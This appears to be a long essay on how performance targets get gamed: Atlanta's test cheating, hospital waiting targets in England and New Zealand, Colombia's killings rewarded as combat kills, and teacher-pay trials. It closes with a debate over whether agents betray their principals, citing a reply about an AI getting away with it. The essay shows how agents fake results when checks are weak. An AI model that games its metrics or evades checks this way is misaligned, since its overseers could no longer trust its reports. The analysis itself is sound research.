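Staff at the next school could see some of the deception, much as a Soviet factory could tell when a delivery recorded on paper never arrived. Michael Milstead, a middle school principal, noticed that many pupils arrived with high scores from their elementary schools but were several grades behind. According to the investigators, his supervisor berated him for raising the matter at a meeting in 2008 and later told him that the district no longer needed him.

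### The 2011 investigation and the trials

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution first questioned some schools' scores in December 2008. Governor Sonny Perdue rejected the district's own inquiry as inadequate and in August 2010 appointed the special investigators, whose team conducted more than 2,100 interviews. In their June 2011 report, they found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 educators, including 38 principals, and 82 of the 178 had confessed.

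The investigators had picked most of the 56 schools because of suspicious erasures, so the proportion with cheating can't be applied to the whole district. But even if there was no cheating at any other school, staff had cheated in about half of the roughly 90 Atlanta schools that gave the test. The investigators traced the misconduct back to 2001. *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, 2011) adds that officials ignored clear warnings from the winter of 2005–06 onwards, and that pressure to meet targets was the primary cause of the cheating.

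The cheating was worst at Parks Middle School. A teacher there slit open the plastic around the test booklets with a razor blade, photocopied them, and resealed the plastic with a cigarette lighter. The testing coordinator would not have allowed cheating, so the principal once took him out for a "retirement lunch" while teachers corrected students' answers. In the principal's first year, the share of eighth-graders who met the mathematics standard rose from 24 to 86 per cent. In another Atlanta classroom, a child who sat under his desk and refused to take the test received a passing score.

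In 2013 a grand jury indicted 35 educators, including Hall. Education Week's *A Cheating Scandal Rocked Atlanta* (2017) explains that prosecutors used a racketeering law written for organised crime because some staff had received bonuses and raises based on false scores. Prosecutors therefore emphasised money more than the investigators had. Twenty-one defendants pleaded guilty, and two, including Hall, died before trial. In April 2015 a jury convicted 11 of the remaining 12.

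The judge sentenced three regional directors to seven years in prison, then cut their terms to three. According to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta Public Schools cheating scandal*, two of the convicted educators lost their appeals and went to prison in 2018. The last five settled in 2024, more than a decade after the indictments. They avoided prison by apologising to the city's children in court and giving up their appeals.

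Some defence lawyers planned to argue on appeal that educators had to answer investigators' questions or risk losing their jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *8 Atlanta educators sentenced to prison in school cheating scandal* (2015). This is a reason for some caution about the confessions, but the answer sheets are independent evidence of widespread cheating.

### How erasure analysis works

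The company that marked the CRCT used an optical scanner that could distinguish a firm pencil mark from the traces of an erased one. A computer then counted each pupil's wrong-to-right changes, which are wrong answers erased and replaced with right ones. Pupils normally make only a few. The company flagged any class whose count was more than three standard deviations above the state average for the same grade and subject.

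The standard deviation measures how much counts usually vary. A class average varies less than a single pupil's count, because careful and careless children partly cancel out. The company therefore divided the standard deviation by the square root of the class size (Sass, Apperson and Bueno, 2015, *The Long-Run Effects of Teacher Cheating on Student Outcomes*).

Suppose pupils across the state average 2 wrong-to-right changes each, with a standard deviation of 2. For a class of 25, the standard deviation of the class average is 2 ÷ √25 = 0.4, so the threshold is 2 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.2 changes per pupil. If a teacher corrects ten answers for each of her five weakest pupils, the class average rises from 2 to 4, which is five standard deviations above the state average, and the company flags the class. If she corrects only five answers for each, the average rises to 3 and the company does not flag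 the class, even though five pupils have each gained five marks.

The investigators wrote that a class had a one in 370 chance of reaching three standard deviations by coincidence. That figure assumes pupils in a class erase independently of one another, which is not quite true. A mathematics coach at one flagged school said he taught pupils who were short of time to mark any answer and correct it later if they could. A whole class that followed this advice would have many honest erasures.

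The comparison with other districts is more convincing. The analysis flagged more than a fifth of classes in 58 per cent of Atlanta's elementary and middle schools (52 of 90), compared with 3 per cent of schools in the rest of Georgia (54 of about 1,800).

In 2010, after the scandal had broken, the state sent monitors to some Atlanta schools, and the erasures largely stopped. At Parks, the share of flagged classes fell from 89.5 to 4 per cent. Several principals suggested that pupils had become afraid to erase anything, but that cannot easily explain the results at two other schools. The investigators concluded that the principal of Cook Elementary had coordinated the cheating there in 2009. The district then moved that principal to a school without monitors, where the share of flagged classes rose from 3.9 to 19.4 per cent, while at Cook it fell from 40.7 to 5 per cent.

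Erasure analysis misses any cheating that happens before a pupil marks an answer. Teachers at some schools used stolen copies of the test to prepare pupils, and others whispered answers or seated weak pupils where they could copy from strong ones. Staff who filled in answers that pupils had left blank also made no erasures. In the first two grades, teachers read the questions aloud and could stress the right option.

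To see how much cheating of this kind took place, Sass and colleagues estimated how many answers were right before any erasures. In schools with many flagged classes in both years, this number fell sharply between 2009 and 2010 in grades 1 and 2 but changed little in the higher grades, so much of the help given to the youngest children had probably left no erasures.

### What happened to the pupils

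For the school district, Sass and colleagues at Georgia State University studied how the cheating had affected pupils. In 2009, 11,553 children had taken at least one test in a flagged class. Teachers had helped some more than others. In reading, more than a third of the pupils in flagged classes had two or fewer wrong-to-right changes, and weaker pupils had more changes than stronger ones.

The researchers used 2013, when the cheating seemed to be over, as the baseline for normal erasing. They classed a pupil's 2009 answers as probably changed by staff if the sheet had more wrong-to-right changes than 95 per cent of pupils made in 2013, which meant more than four in reading or English, or more than five in mathematics. They identified 7,064 of the children this way. The total must include some honest sheets, because a few per cent of pupils exceed the limit in any normal year, and it leaves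 out children whose teachers told them the answers.

Measuring the harm was harder. Many of these pupils had never had an honest score, so there was no earlier result to compare with later ones. Nor could the researchers simply compare cheated pupils with the others, because teachers had chosen the weaker ones to begin with. They therefore used the score from 2010, the first test under supervision, as a measure of each pupil's real ability, and estimated an equation of this form:

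later score = constant + δ × cheated + λ × 2010 score + effects of background + error

Here "cheated" is 1 for a pupil whose answers staff had probably changed and 0 for anyone else. Background includes sex, race, disability and eligibility for free or reduced-price school lunches. δ is the difference in later scores between a cheated pupil and an otherwise similar one who had done equally well in 2010. The researchers estimated it across all pupils, then within schools, and finally within classes.

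In reading, cheated pupils later scored 0.06 to 0.14 standard deviations lower than similar pupils, and the losses in English were about the same. These losses amount to between a quarter and a half of what a middle school pupil normally learns in a year. In mathematics, children who had been in grades 1 and 2 lost 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, but older children showed no clear loss. Cheated pupils missed at most about one extra day of school a year, and their behaviour hardly differed from that of other pupils.

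The true harm could be larger, because any loss the cheating had caused by the spring of 2010 is already included in the 2010 scores, and the comparison misses it. The estimates could also be too high, because one test is an inexact measure of ability. After a year of lessons, teachers knew which pupils were struggling, and they may have corrected the answer sheets of children who were weaker than their 2010 scores suggest. Those children would have done worse later even if nobody had changed their answers. But the same bias should have produced losses in mathematics among older pupils, and none appeared, so it probably doesn't explain the whole loss in reading.

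A falsely high score could hurt a child in several ways. Most obviously, a pupil who appears to meet the standard doesn't get extra help. The governor's office said that thousands of children had missed remedial teaching because of this. Sass and colleagues caution that research on summer school and on repeating a year is mixed, with benefits mainly for younger children. A pupil may also work less after an undeserved success, or lose confidence on learning that it was false. Teachers who can correct the answers afterwards also have less reason to teach well.

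But poor teaching would have hurt the whole class, so it cannot explain why pupils whose answers were changed fell behind their classmates. Comparisons within classes mostly gave the largest losses, which fits missed help or a change in the pupils' own effort better. Those comparisons are also the most exposed to bias from teachers choosing whose answers to change.

The district did not begin tutoring and mentoring the affected pupils until January 2016, by which time several thousand had graduated, dropped out or moved away. After three semesters and $7.5 million, Sass found a small improvement in grades and otherwise mostly inconclusive results, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *APS tries to aid cheating victims but impact is small*. Most participants were already in high school, where even a good programme can't easily make up for years of weak reading.

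### The federal test

After the investigation, Hall maintained that pupils had made "real and dramatic" progress whatever had happened on the state test. She pointed to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils nationwide. No teacher's job depended on it, and its format left little room for tampering. The head of the federal agency that runs the NAEP said an investigation had found no evidence of cheating on it in Atlanta (Robelen, *Urban Districts Post Gains in NAEP Math*, Education Week, 2011). The NAEP is an independent measure, like the insurance claims Franklin Zimring used to check New York's car theft figures.

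*A Preliminary Analysis of Atlanta's Performance* (Stedman, 2011) collected the city's results up to 2009, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution later reported the 2013 results. The table gives average eighth-grade scores on the test's 500-point scale.

| | 2003 | 2009 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Atlanta | 244 | 259 | 267 |
| Mathematics, nation | 276 | 282 | 284 |
| Gap in mathematics | 32 | 23 | 17 |
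| Reading, Atlanta | 240 | 250 | 255 |
| Reading, nation | 261 | 262 | 266 |
| Gap in reading | 21 | 12 | 11 |

Atlanta's eighth-graders also improved more than those in large cities as a whole. Between 2003 and 2013 they gained 23 points in mathematics and 15 in reading, compared with 14 and 9 in large cities. Campbell's law, a close relative of Goodhart's law, holds that using an indicator for decisions corrupts it. In *Campbell's Law, Cheating, and Atlanta's NAEP Score Gains*, the education analyst Chad Aldeman objected to commentators who treated Atlanta as a simple case of this law. He condemned the cheating but thought the progress was dramatic.

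Stedman, an education researcher and critic of test-based reform, was much less impressed. He noted that gains of 9 to 15 points were small on a 500-point scale, that progress had slowed by 2009, and that pupils were still one to two years behind the nation. Fewer than a quarter reached the level the test's designers call proficient. He also found it odd that 11 of the 15 points gained in eighth-grade mathematics came between 2005 and 2007.

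The full 500-point scale is a poor standard for judging the gain, because hardly anyone scores near 0 or 500. The average American eighth-grader scores only about 45 points above the average fourth-grader, so 15 points is worth more than a year of schooling. Stedman warned that such conversions can mislead, but he put Atlanta's eighth-graders at a reading level of grade 5.7 in 2002 and 6.9 in 2009, and called this "a striking gain". The jump of 2005–07 remains unexplained. If a lucky sample had caused it, scores should have fallen in the next round, but they kept rising. Stedman is right that the level was still low, but a low level doesn't rule out a real improvement.

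A more serious objection is that the mix of pupils may have changed. Atlanta demolished most of its large public housing projects in the 1990s and 2000s, and richer families moved into parts of the city. If, for example, poorer pupils average 240 and richer pupils 280, and the share of richer pupils grows from 10 to 25 per cent, the district's average rises from 244 to 250 without any child learning more.

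There is weak evidence that something like this happened. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that pupils who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches were further behind their classmates in 2013 than in 2003, in both subjects and both grades. An influx of better-off children could widen the gap, but so could teaching that helped all pupils, especially better-off ones. The citywide averages cannot separate the effect of changes in the schools from the effect of changes in who attended them. Comparing pupils of similar background over time would narrow the possibilities.

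### Why the effect of the targets is unknown

Atlanta clearly meets the first criterion for an outright failure. In 2009, pupils in flagged classes scored about half a standard deviation higher on the CRCT, the state test, than pupils from the investigated schools did under supervision a year later. State and federal test scores had diverged, but both had risen, so the official scores exaggerated an improvement that also appeared on the independent federal test.

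The second test is whether pupils learned more than they would have without the targets. Hall's defenders can point to faster gains than in other cities, but those cities' schools were also under pressure from No Child Left Behind, so the comparison is not with schools free of such pressure. Hall also brought in new teaching programmes and many new principals. Michael Casserly, whose organisation represents big-city school districts, credited the gains to literacy work, higher standards and better teaching. He had an interest in a favourable account, but even if he was right, the targets were one part of the reforms he was describing.

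The critics cannot isolate the effect of the targets either. Showing that the targets achieved nothing would require an estimate of what scores would have been without them, and the city's NAEP results begin only in 2002, after Hall's programme had started. No Atlanta schools were exempt, so there is no comparison group like those in trials that pay only some teachers for test scores.

Scores after 2009 give only limited evidence about the effects of the targets and the cheating. The gap in mathematics narrowed by 1.5 points a year between 2003 and 2009, and it kept narrowing at the same rate until 2013, after monitors had arrived and Hall had left. That progress therefore did not depend on the cheating or on her personal pressure, though the targets may have started habits that lasted. In reading, the gap narrowed by 9 points under Hall and by just 1 in the next four years. The eighth-graders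 of 2013 had been in fourth grade in 2009, when the cheating was widespread, so lasting harm to their reading is one of several possible reasons for the slowdown.

For the third test, subtracting the cheated pupils' losses from the citywide gains would count those losses twice, because the average already includes those pupils' scores. A loss of the size that Sass and colleagues found, among a minority of children, would lower the average only slightly. But the loss fell mainly on children who were already doing poorly, and an average gives their scores no extra weight.

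Other harms do not appear in the scores. About 150 educators resigned, retired or lost appeals to keep their jobs, and the district punished staff who had reported cheating. Schools may also have neglected science and other subjects that counted for less, but Atlanta had only one NAEP result in science by 2009, so there is no trend to examine.

The regime very probably did more harm than good to the children whose answers staff changed. For the district as a whole, the targets were a partial success if they produced a substantial part of the rise in mathematics and reading scores, and an outright failure if the rise came from new teaching programmes or new families. The federal scores make partial success more plausible than it would seem from the trials alone, but they do not rule out failure.

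## Studies with a comparison group: hospital targets, army rewards and teacher pay

Every school in Atlanta came under the superintendent's targets, so nobody can say how much pupils would have learned without them. Most of the famous cases have the same problem. To estimate the net effect of a metric regime, researchers need a comparison group of people in similar circumstances who worked without it or under a weaker version.

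The surest way to get a comparison group is to assign the policy at random. If schools are chosen at random to pay their teachers for results, for example, they should be alike in everything else to the schools that were not chosen. Governments rarely do this, so researchers often compare changes over time instead. If waits fall by 20 days in a region with targets and by 15 days in a region without them, the estimated effect of the targets is a 5-day reduction. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for lasting differences between the regions, but it assumes that waits would have changed equally in both if neither had adopted targets.

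### Waiting lists in England and Scotland

In 1999 the British government handed control of health services in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to new administrations. England then adopted strict waiting-time targets for planned operations. From March 2001 no patient there was supposed to wait more than 18 months for admission to hospital, and the limit fell in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Officials checked waiting times every month and published the results, and managers of failing hospitals could lose their jobs. Scotland instead kept an older 12-month guarantee, with exceptions and little enforcement.

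*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) used this split as a natural experiment, comparing hospital records from the two years before the handover with those from the four years after April 2000. The table shows how waits changed, in days, after allowing for a trend common to both countries. The 90th percentile is the wait that nine patients in ten did not exceed.

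| | Scotland | England | Estimated effect of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | +12.0 | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| 90th percentile | +48.2 | −7.3 | −55.4 |

On the English figures alone, the targets would seem to have done almost nothing for the average patient. The estimated benefit comes mostly from waits lengthening in Scotland but not in England, so it assumes that English waits would have lengthened too without the targets. Scotland was reorganising its health service at the time, which could have lengthened its waits. But Wales and Northern Ireland, which also had no strict targets, did badly too. Bevan and Hood report that at the end of March 2003 almost nobody on the English list had waited more than a year, compared with 10 per cent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

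Propper and colleagues also compared English hospitals with one another. For each quarter, they calculated the share of a hospital's waiting patients who would breach the limit unless treated within three months. When that share rose by one percentage point, the hospital admitted almost 1 per cent more patients. This makes it more likely that the targets, and not some other English policy, produced the result.

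Hospitals could have shortened waits by neglecting other work, but the researchers found little sign of this. Relative to Scotland, English hospitals admitted 11 per cent more patients for planned treatment, without taking fewer emergencies or sending patients home sooner. Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.33 percentage points for all admissions and by 2.1 points for heart attacks. This fall should not be credited to the targets, because a hospital's death rates did not change with the pressure it was under. It is safer to conclude that treated patients came to no measurable harm.

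Managers manipulated the lists. They could suspend a patient who was temporarily unfit or unavailable, which stopped the count of their waiting time, or remove the patient from the list. A one-point rise in pressure led to about 2 per cent more suspensions and nearly 3 per cent more removals. Some of this may have been overdue tidying, but Propper and colleagues could not follow the patients who came off the lists, some of whom may have been treated late or not at all.

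### Response times, surveys and missed appointments

Evidence from elsewhere in the English health service shows how inaccurate the official figures could be. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, before the target counted towards published ratings, some reached only 40 per cent. By the end of 2002–03, the first year it counted heavily, even the worst reported nearly 70 per cent.

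Inspectors then found that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. In an accurate record, the number of arrivals declines unevenly from minute to minute. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes and very few arrivals just after it, which strongly suggests that staff had rewritten times of between eight and nine minutes. Services also had some freedom to decide which emergency calls counted as life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10 per cent in some places to over 50 per cent in others.

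Emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours of arrival. The official share of patients who met the limit rose from 77 per cent in 2002 to 96 per cent in 2004–05, a gain of 19 percentage points. In independent patient surveys, the share reporting a visit of under four hours rose from 69 per cent in 2002–03 to 77 per cent two years later, a gain of 8 points. Patients misjudge time, but probably in much the same way in both surveys. On these figures, less than half of the official improvement was real.

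Some departments made patients wait outside in ambulances so that the clock would start later. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when officials measured performance. In the most serious case of harm that Bevan and Hood describe, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients without falsifying records, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

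Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, reached a very different conclusion about the four-hour limit. They used data from all 155 English hospital trusts, the bodies that run the hospitals, to look for gaming and effort substitution (neglect of work that isn't measured). They found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of the side effects critics had predicted.

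The disagreement is partly about what each kind of evidence can detect. Inspectors can prove that one hospital cheated without showing that cheating was common. An analysis of every trust can rule out a large, widespread side effect, but it may miss practices that a minority of trusts adopted or that the data do not record. Every trust was also subject to the target, so Kelman and Friedman had no comparison group.

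### The spike at four hours

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied the four-hour limit without an untreated comparison group, using records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then the target required departments to deal with 95 per cent of patients within four hours. A hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average patient.

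A graph of how long these visits lasted rises and falls fairly smoothly, except for a very large spike just before four hours. Economists call this bunching at a threshold. They developed methods for analysing it in studies of taxpayers, who often report incomes just below the point where a higher tax rate begins. Records from a large American hospital show no spike at four hours, so the target very likely caused the English one.

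To estimate what would have happened without the target, the researchers assumed that it affected only visits lasting between three hours and six hours 40 minutes. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of shorter and longer visits and extended it across the gap. The difference between the curve and the actual numbers shows how many patients departments hurried through before the deadline.

Effects on health are harder to estimate, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, and moving them forward changes the mix of people who leave just before four hours. Suppose that, without a target, 1,000 patients would leave in the hour before the deadline, and 2 per cent of them would die within 30 days. The target brings forward another 300, of whom 4 per cent would have died. If speed made no difference to health, 20 + 12 = 32 of the 1,300 would die. If only 28 die, the target has prevented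 four deaths, an eighth of the number expected.

With this method, Gruber and colleagues estimated that the target shortened waits by 19 minutes, or 8 per cent, for patients in the affected range. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye raised the estimate to 21 minutes in a 2019 revision and kept that figure in the published version (2023). Most of that average reduction comes from patients who would otherwise have stayed past the deadline, whose visits were 59 minutes shorter.

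The target also changed medical decisions. Doctors ordered about 5 per cent more tests, and the chance of admission to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points, or 12 per cent. The additional admissions led to no detectable increase in procedures or in time spent in hospital, so doctors probably admitted many of these patients just to end their measured wait. The government paid hospitals by type of case, so its inpatient payments still rose by about 5 per cent. The study of 155 trusts had not found this distortion.

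Deaths within 30 days nevertheless fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent, among the affected patients. After a year the reduction was only 3 per cent, mostly because many more people die in a year than in a month, so a similar number of prevented deaths is a smaller share of the total. The extra cost was $129 per patient. Gruber and colleagues calculate that, if each prevented death adds just one year of life, the target cost about $43,000 per year of life gained. That is slightly above the range that British health economists usually consider good value and well below the American range.

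Faster care, rather than the additional admissions, seems to have saved these lives. Among 36 groups of diagnoses, mortality fell most in those with the largest drop in waits. When wards were crowded, departments had less room to admit people just to meet the deadline, but the estimated effect on mortality was about the same. Most of the reduction in mortality was in conditions known to benefit from rapid treatment, according to the 2019 revision.

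The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that departments did not choose whom to hurry. If they moved the healthier slow patients forward and left the sickest waiting, the method would overestimate how many of the hurried patients should have died, and would count the difference as lives saved. The researchers checked age, sex and arrival by ambulance, and found only a tiny imbalance in sex. But those three factors explain only about 6 per cent of the variation in mortality, and a doctor at the bedside knows far more about who is likely to die. A 14 per cent reduction in mortality is also very large for an average change of about 20 minutes.

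Other evidence makes some benefit plausible. Simon Jones, Chris Moulton and colleagues reported in 2022 that patients who spent longer in English emergency departments before admission were more likely to die within 30 days, even after adjusting for age, illness and other characteristics. They estimated one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival. Their study also has a selection problem, since difficult cases take longer, but it does not rely on the spike.

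Gruber and colleagues estimated the deadline's effect while hospitals kept the staff and computer systems they had acquired to meet it. The effect of the whole policy since 2004 could be larger or smaller. Even so, the four-hour target is the best-supported partial success among these cases, because patients were probably better off although hospitals distorted their decisions to meet it.

### Gaming that came after the gains

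New Zealand copied the idea in 2009 with a six-hour limit. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined the times recorded at four hospitals from 2007 to 2012 for signs of gaming. If staff record honestly, about one in ten visits lasting 360 to 369 minutes should show exactly 360, the last minute within the limit. At one hospital the share reached 24 per cent. In 2009 only one hospital had a visible spike in recorded times just before six hours, but by 2012 all four did.

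Hospitals relied increasingly on short-stay units, where a patient could remain under observation after the clock had stopped. At the hospital that started in the worst position, the official share of patients within the limit rose from 55.5 to 97.8 per cent. In 2012 about a quarter of its emergency patients had recorded visits of 15 minutes or less, because patients referred by family doctors went straight to a short-stay unit. This can be good care, but those patients never really used the emergency department.

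Sixty-eight interviews with clinicians and managers helped to explain the pattern. Gaming increased after the hospitals had made their real improvements. Where it was most common, senior managers' strategies contributed more to it than the motives of front-line staff. Nobody outside the hospitals verified the times. All four hospitals had the target, so the study cannot estimate its net effect. It does show that the balance between real improvement and gaming can worsen as a target gets older, as it did at Wells Fargo. An evaluation in a target's second year may find a success that has disappeared by the sixth.

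### Rewards for reported deaths in Colombia

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002 after promising to defeat the country's left-wing guerrillas. He greatly expanded the army, and commanders pressed their units hard for results, which they measured largely by the number of guerrillas killed. Soldiers who reported kills received leave, medals, money and promotions. One soldier told a United Nations investigator that his unit got 15 days of holiday for a killing, and that soldiers tried to earn time off before important festivals.

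A secret directive of November 2005 set out payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups. It was meant for civilian informants but did not exclude soldiers, some of whom collected the money. The number of rewards was limited for guerrilla leaders but not for the rank and file. A unit did not need approval before an operation and could justify a killing with intelligence it produced afterwards.

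Soldiers began to murder civilians and report them as guerrillas killed in combat. They lured victims to remote places, often with false promises, shot them, and put weapons beside the bodies. Some of the staging was careless, and investigators found one victim with his boots on the wrong feet and unfired guns in the hands of others. Colombians call these murders "false positives". The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court created under the 2016 peace agreement, announced in 2021 that the army had killed at least 6,402 people in this way between 2002 and 2008.

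In *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of the rewards in 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. Because the rewards applied across the whole country, the researchers compared places where they expected a stronger effect with places where they expected a weaker one.

One comparison was between brigades led by colonels and brigades led by generals. The army had grown faster than it could produce generals, so it put colonels in charge of many brigades. Promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian military career, and colonels had more to gain from a high body count than generals did. The other comparison used the quality of local courts, since investigators and judges determine how likely a false report is to come to light. The researchers measured court quality by the share of complaints against public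 officials between 1995 and 1999 that concerned the judiciary.

They also needed to rule out a less sinister explanation, that civilians died by accident because the army was fighting harder. If so, deaths of real guerrillas should have risen in the same places. They counted murders using a Jesuit research centre's records, which drew on press reports and local clergy, rather than the army's own figures. The records are conservative and list only 1,513 victims between 1988 and 2011, so they miss most of the murders in the court's count.

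From 2003 to 2008, when rewards were strong, false positives rose significantly more where colonels were in command and where courts were weak. Trends in these places had not differed from those elsewhere before 2003, and the gaps in false positives disappeared after 2008, even though colonels by then led more brigades than ever. Deaths of real guerrillas did not rise more where courts were weak, which counts against the explanation that the victims were killed by accident.

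These differences are modest. The estimates imply that there would have been about 6.5 per cent fewer false positives if generals had led every brigade, and about 10 per cent fewer if every municipality had had courts as good as the best. Either change would have altered the number of real guerrillas killed by at most about 2 per cent. The average number of incidents per municipality rose from 0.010 per year before 2003 to 0.132 during the reward period, then fell to 0.007. Rank and courts therefore explain where the murders were most common, but only a small part of why there were so many. The national rise coincided with the rewards, but also with a much larger army and a new phase of the war. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that their estimates do not prove causation.

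The history of one brigade supports this interpretation. A colonel who confessed to 57 false positives said that his commander, also a colonel, set quotas for killings and wanted the brigade to top the national list. A general then took over, investigated the reports and dismissed the man who later confessed. The brigade's reported killings fell from 181 to 60 a year.

The researchers found no discernible gain in security to offset the murders. Attacks by guerrillas and paramilitaries did not fall more in places with more colonels, and the local courts there got worse. Guerrilla attacks did fall by about two-thirds across the country, and the larger army may deserve some of the credit, but a government can recruit soldiers without rewarding kills. Where officers had the most reason to respond to the rewards, the effect seems to have been more civilian deaths and no additional safety. Unless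 the rewards had some large benefit that the comparison missed, they were an outright failure, and one of the clearest on record.

The failure also lasted for years. The government changed the reward rules and dismissed senior officers only after journalists reported in 2008 on the murder of 22 men from Soacha, a town on the edge of Bogotá. People with power over the army could have stopped the practice earlier, but they received reports of success.

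### Paying teachers for test scores

Researchers have tested rewards for teachers in randomised experiments. In one, Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer randomly assigned half of 100 primary schools in western Kenya to a programme that ran in 1998 and 1999. It offered teachers prizes worth between 21 and 43 per cent of a month's salary if their school had among the best or most improved results in the district exams. To stop schools from keeping weak pupils at home, the programme gave a low mark to any pupil who missed the exam.

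Scores rose by about 0.14 standard deviations in the second year on the exams that determined the prizes, but not on a separate exam that carried no reward. The gains did not last after the programme ended. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exam. The prizes led to more practice for the rewarded test, which raised scores without any need for cheating, but their net effect on what pupils knew was close to zero.

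Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman got a much better result in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They randomly divided 300 rural government schools into three equal groups. In the first, each teacher could earn a bonus based on the average improvement of their own pupils. In the second, teachers shared a bonus based on the whole school's improvement, and in the third there was no bonus. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. They also did better in science and social studies, which didn't count toward the bonus.

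Muralidharan later followed the schools for five years. Pupils whose teachers had been on individual bonuses throughout primary school were 0.54 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.35 ahead in language. The shared bonus had much weaker effects.

The size of the reward does not explain the difference between the two countries. The average Indian bonus was about 3 per cent of annual pay, or roughly a third of a month's salary, which is in the middle of the Kenyan range. But the tests differed. In Andhra Pradesh an outside organisation ran them, and they included questions that pupils could not answer by rote, so even teaching to the test meant teaching a good deal of the subject. Indian teachers also earned more for every additional point of improvement, whereas Kenyan teachers earned a reward only if their school beat others. The two trials differ in too many ways to tell which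 difference mattered most.

Meta-analyses suggest that the typical effect is small. In a 2021 meta-analysis of mostly American studies, Lam Pham, Tuan Nguyen and Matthew Springer found that merit pay for teachers produced an average gain of about 0.04 standard deviations in test scores. Ed Gerrish's 2016 meta-analysis of performance management in public bodies, which covers 2,188 estimates from 49 studies, found a small positive effect on average and a considerably larger one where organisations followed recommended management practices.

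If the published studies are a fair sample, these averages support Robin Hanson's expectation of modest losses and a net benefit. They are less informative about the worst cases. When a scheme is evaluated by its own indicator, gaming may be counted as improvement, and an average of estimates gives no extra weight to a scheme in which people died.

### Checks, rewards and the cost of faking

The model that Acemoglu and colleagues use for the Colombian army helps to explain why similar rewards produce such different results. An officer can put effort into real work or into faking it. In the simplest version, where neither affects the other, the amounts he chooses are:

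real effort = reward ÷ difficulty of real work

faking = reward × credit that fakes earn ÷ difficulty of faking

The reward includes career prospects as well as money. The credit for fakes runs from 0, when checks catch every fake, to 1, when a fake earns as much as real work. Suppose the reward is 10, the difficulty of real work is 2, the difficulty of faking is 1, and the credit for fakes is 0.5. The officer then puts 5 units of effort into real work and 5 into faking. If better courts reduce the credit to 0.1, faking drops to 1 while real effort stays at 5. If the government doubles the reward instead, real effort and faking both rise to 10.

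A stronger reward thus increases real work and faking in the same proportion, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm each fake does. A false ambulance time misleads officials, and people may die if it hides a shortage of crews. In Colombia every fake was a murder, so no plausible amount of real effort could have justified it. In the model, real work and faking can also compete for the same time. If they compete strongly enough and faking is more rewarding, the officer gives up real work altogether.

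This fits the English hospitals, where managers risked their jobs and the checks on data were patchy, yet patients still gained. Hospitals could fake their figures, but they could also shorten waits by treating more people, and they had extra money to do so. Patients also knew how long they had waited and could report it in a survey. In Colombia, the victims could not contradict the soldiers' reports, and the soldiers controlled the evidence. Finding and fighting real guerrillas was also dangerous, and it became harder as they withdrew to remote areas.

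Two schemes in the Indian district of Udaipur come close to isolating the effect of outside checks. In the first, Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan worked with Seva Mandir, a charity that ran small village schools. They randomly chose about half of the schools, where a pupil photographed the teacher at the start and end of each day with a tamper-resistant camera that stamped the time. Teachers' pay depended on how many days of attendance the photographs showed. Teachers in these schools were absent 21 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in the other schools, and after a year their pupils scored 0.17 standard deviations higher.

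In the second study, Abhijit Banerjee, Duflo and Rachel Glennerster worked with the same charity and the local health administration to get government nurses to turn up at their clinics. The nurses used machines that stamped the time, and the administration was to cut the pay of those who were absent too often. Attendance improved sharply for about six months. Then the administration began to excuse more and more absences as "exempt days", and after 16 months the nurses under the scheme were at work no more often than nurses outside it. The machines still recorded the time correctly, and nurses had no need to tamper with them once the superiors who decided which absences counted were willing to excuse absences.

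## Which stories of failure and success get told

Robin Hanson expects modest losses from delegation because economists have mostly found modest ones. In his reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong argues that economists study agents where institutions are strong. A manager who robs the shareholders too openly risks a lawsuit or prison. In politics there may be nobody to punish a betrayal, and agents have done far worse to the people they served.

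Hanson had imagined a child ruler who needed capable advisers, and Armstrong responded with historical examples of child rulers. The protector of Edward V of England took the throne himself in 1483, as Richard III, and probably had the boy killed. In Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old Athitayawong after a reign of 36 days.

Readers who commented on the post objected that Armstrong had picked his rulers because they fell. Selecting cases by their outcome distorts any estimate of how common that outcome is. One reader proposed a better test, checking whether advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones. If they did not, that would be some evidence that a wide gap in ability between ruler and adviser does not make betrayal more likely. Armstrong answered that he had used deposed rulers as an example of an agency problem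 that economists seldom list.

Armstrong's examples of deposed kings show that delegation can end in ruin. But Hanson was talking about the usual result, and the examples leave out rulers whose advisers stayed loyal. Collections of cases about targets have the same weakness, and the choice of cases can favour either side.

### Why failures stay hidden

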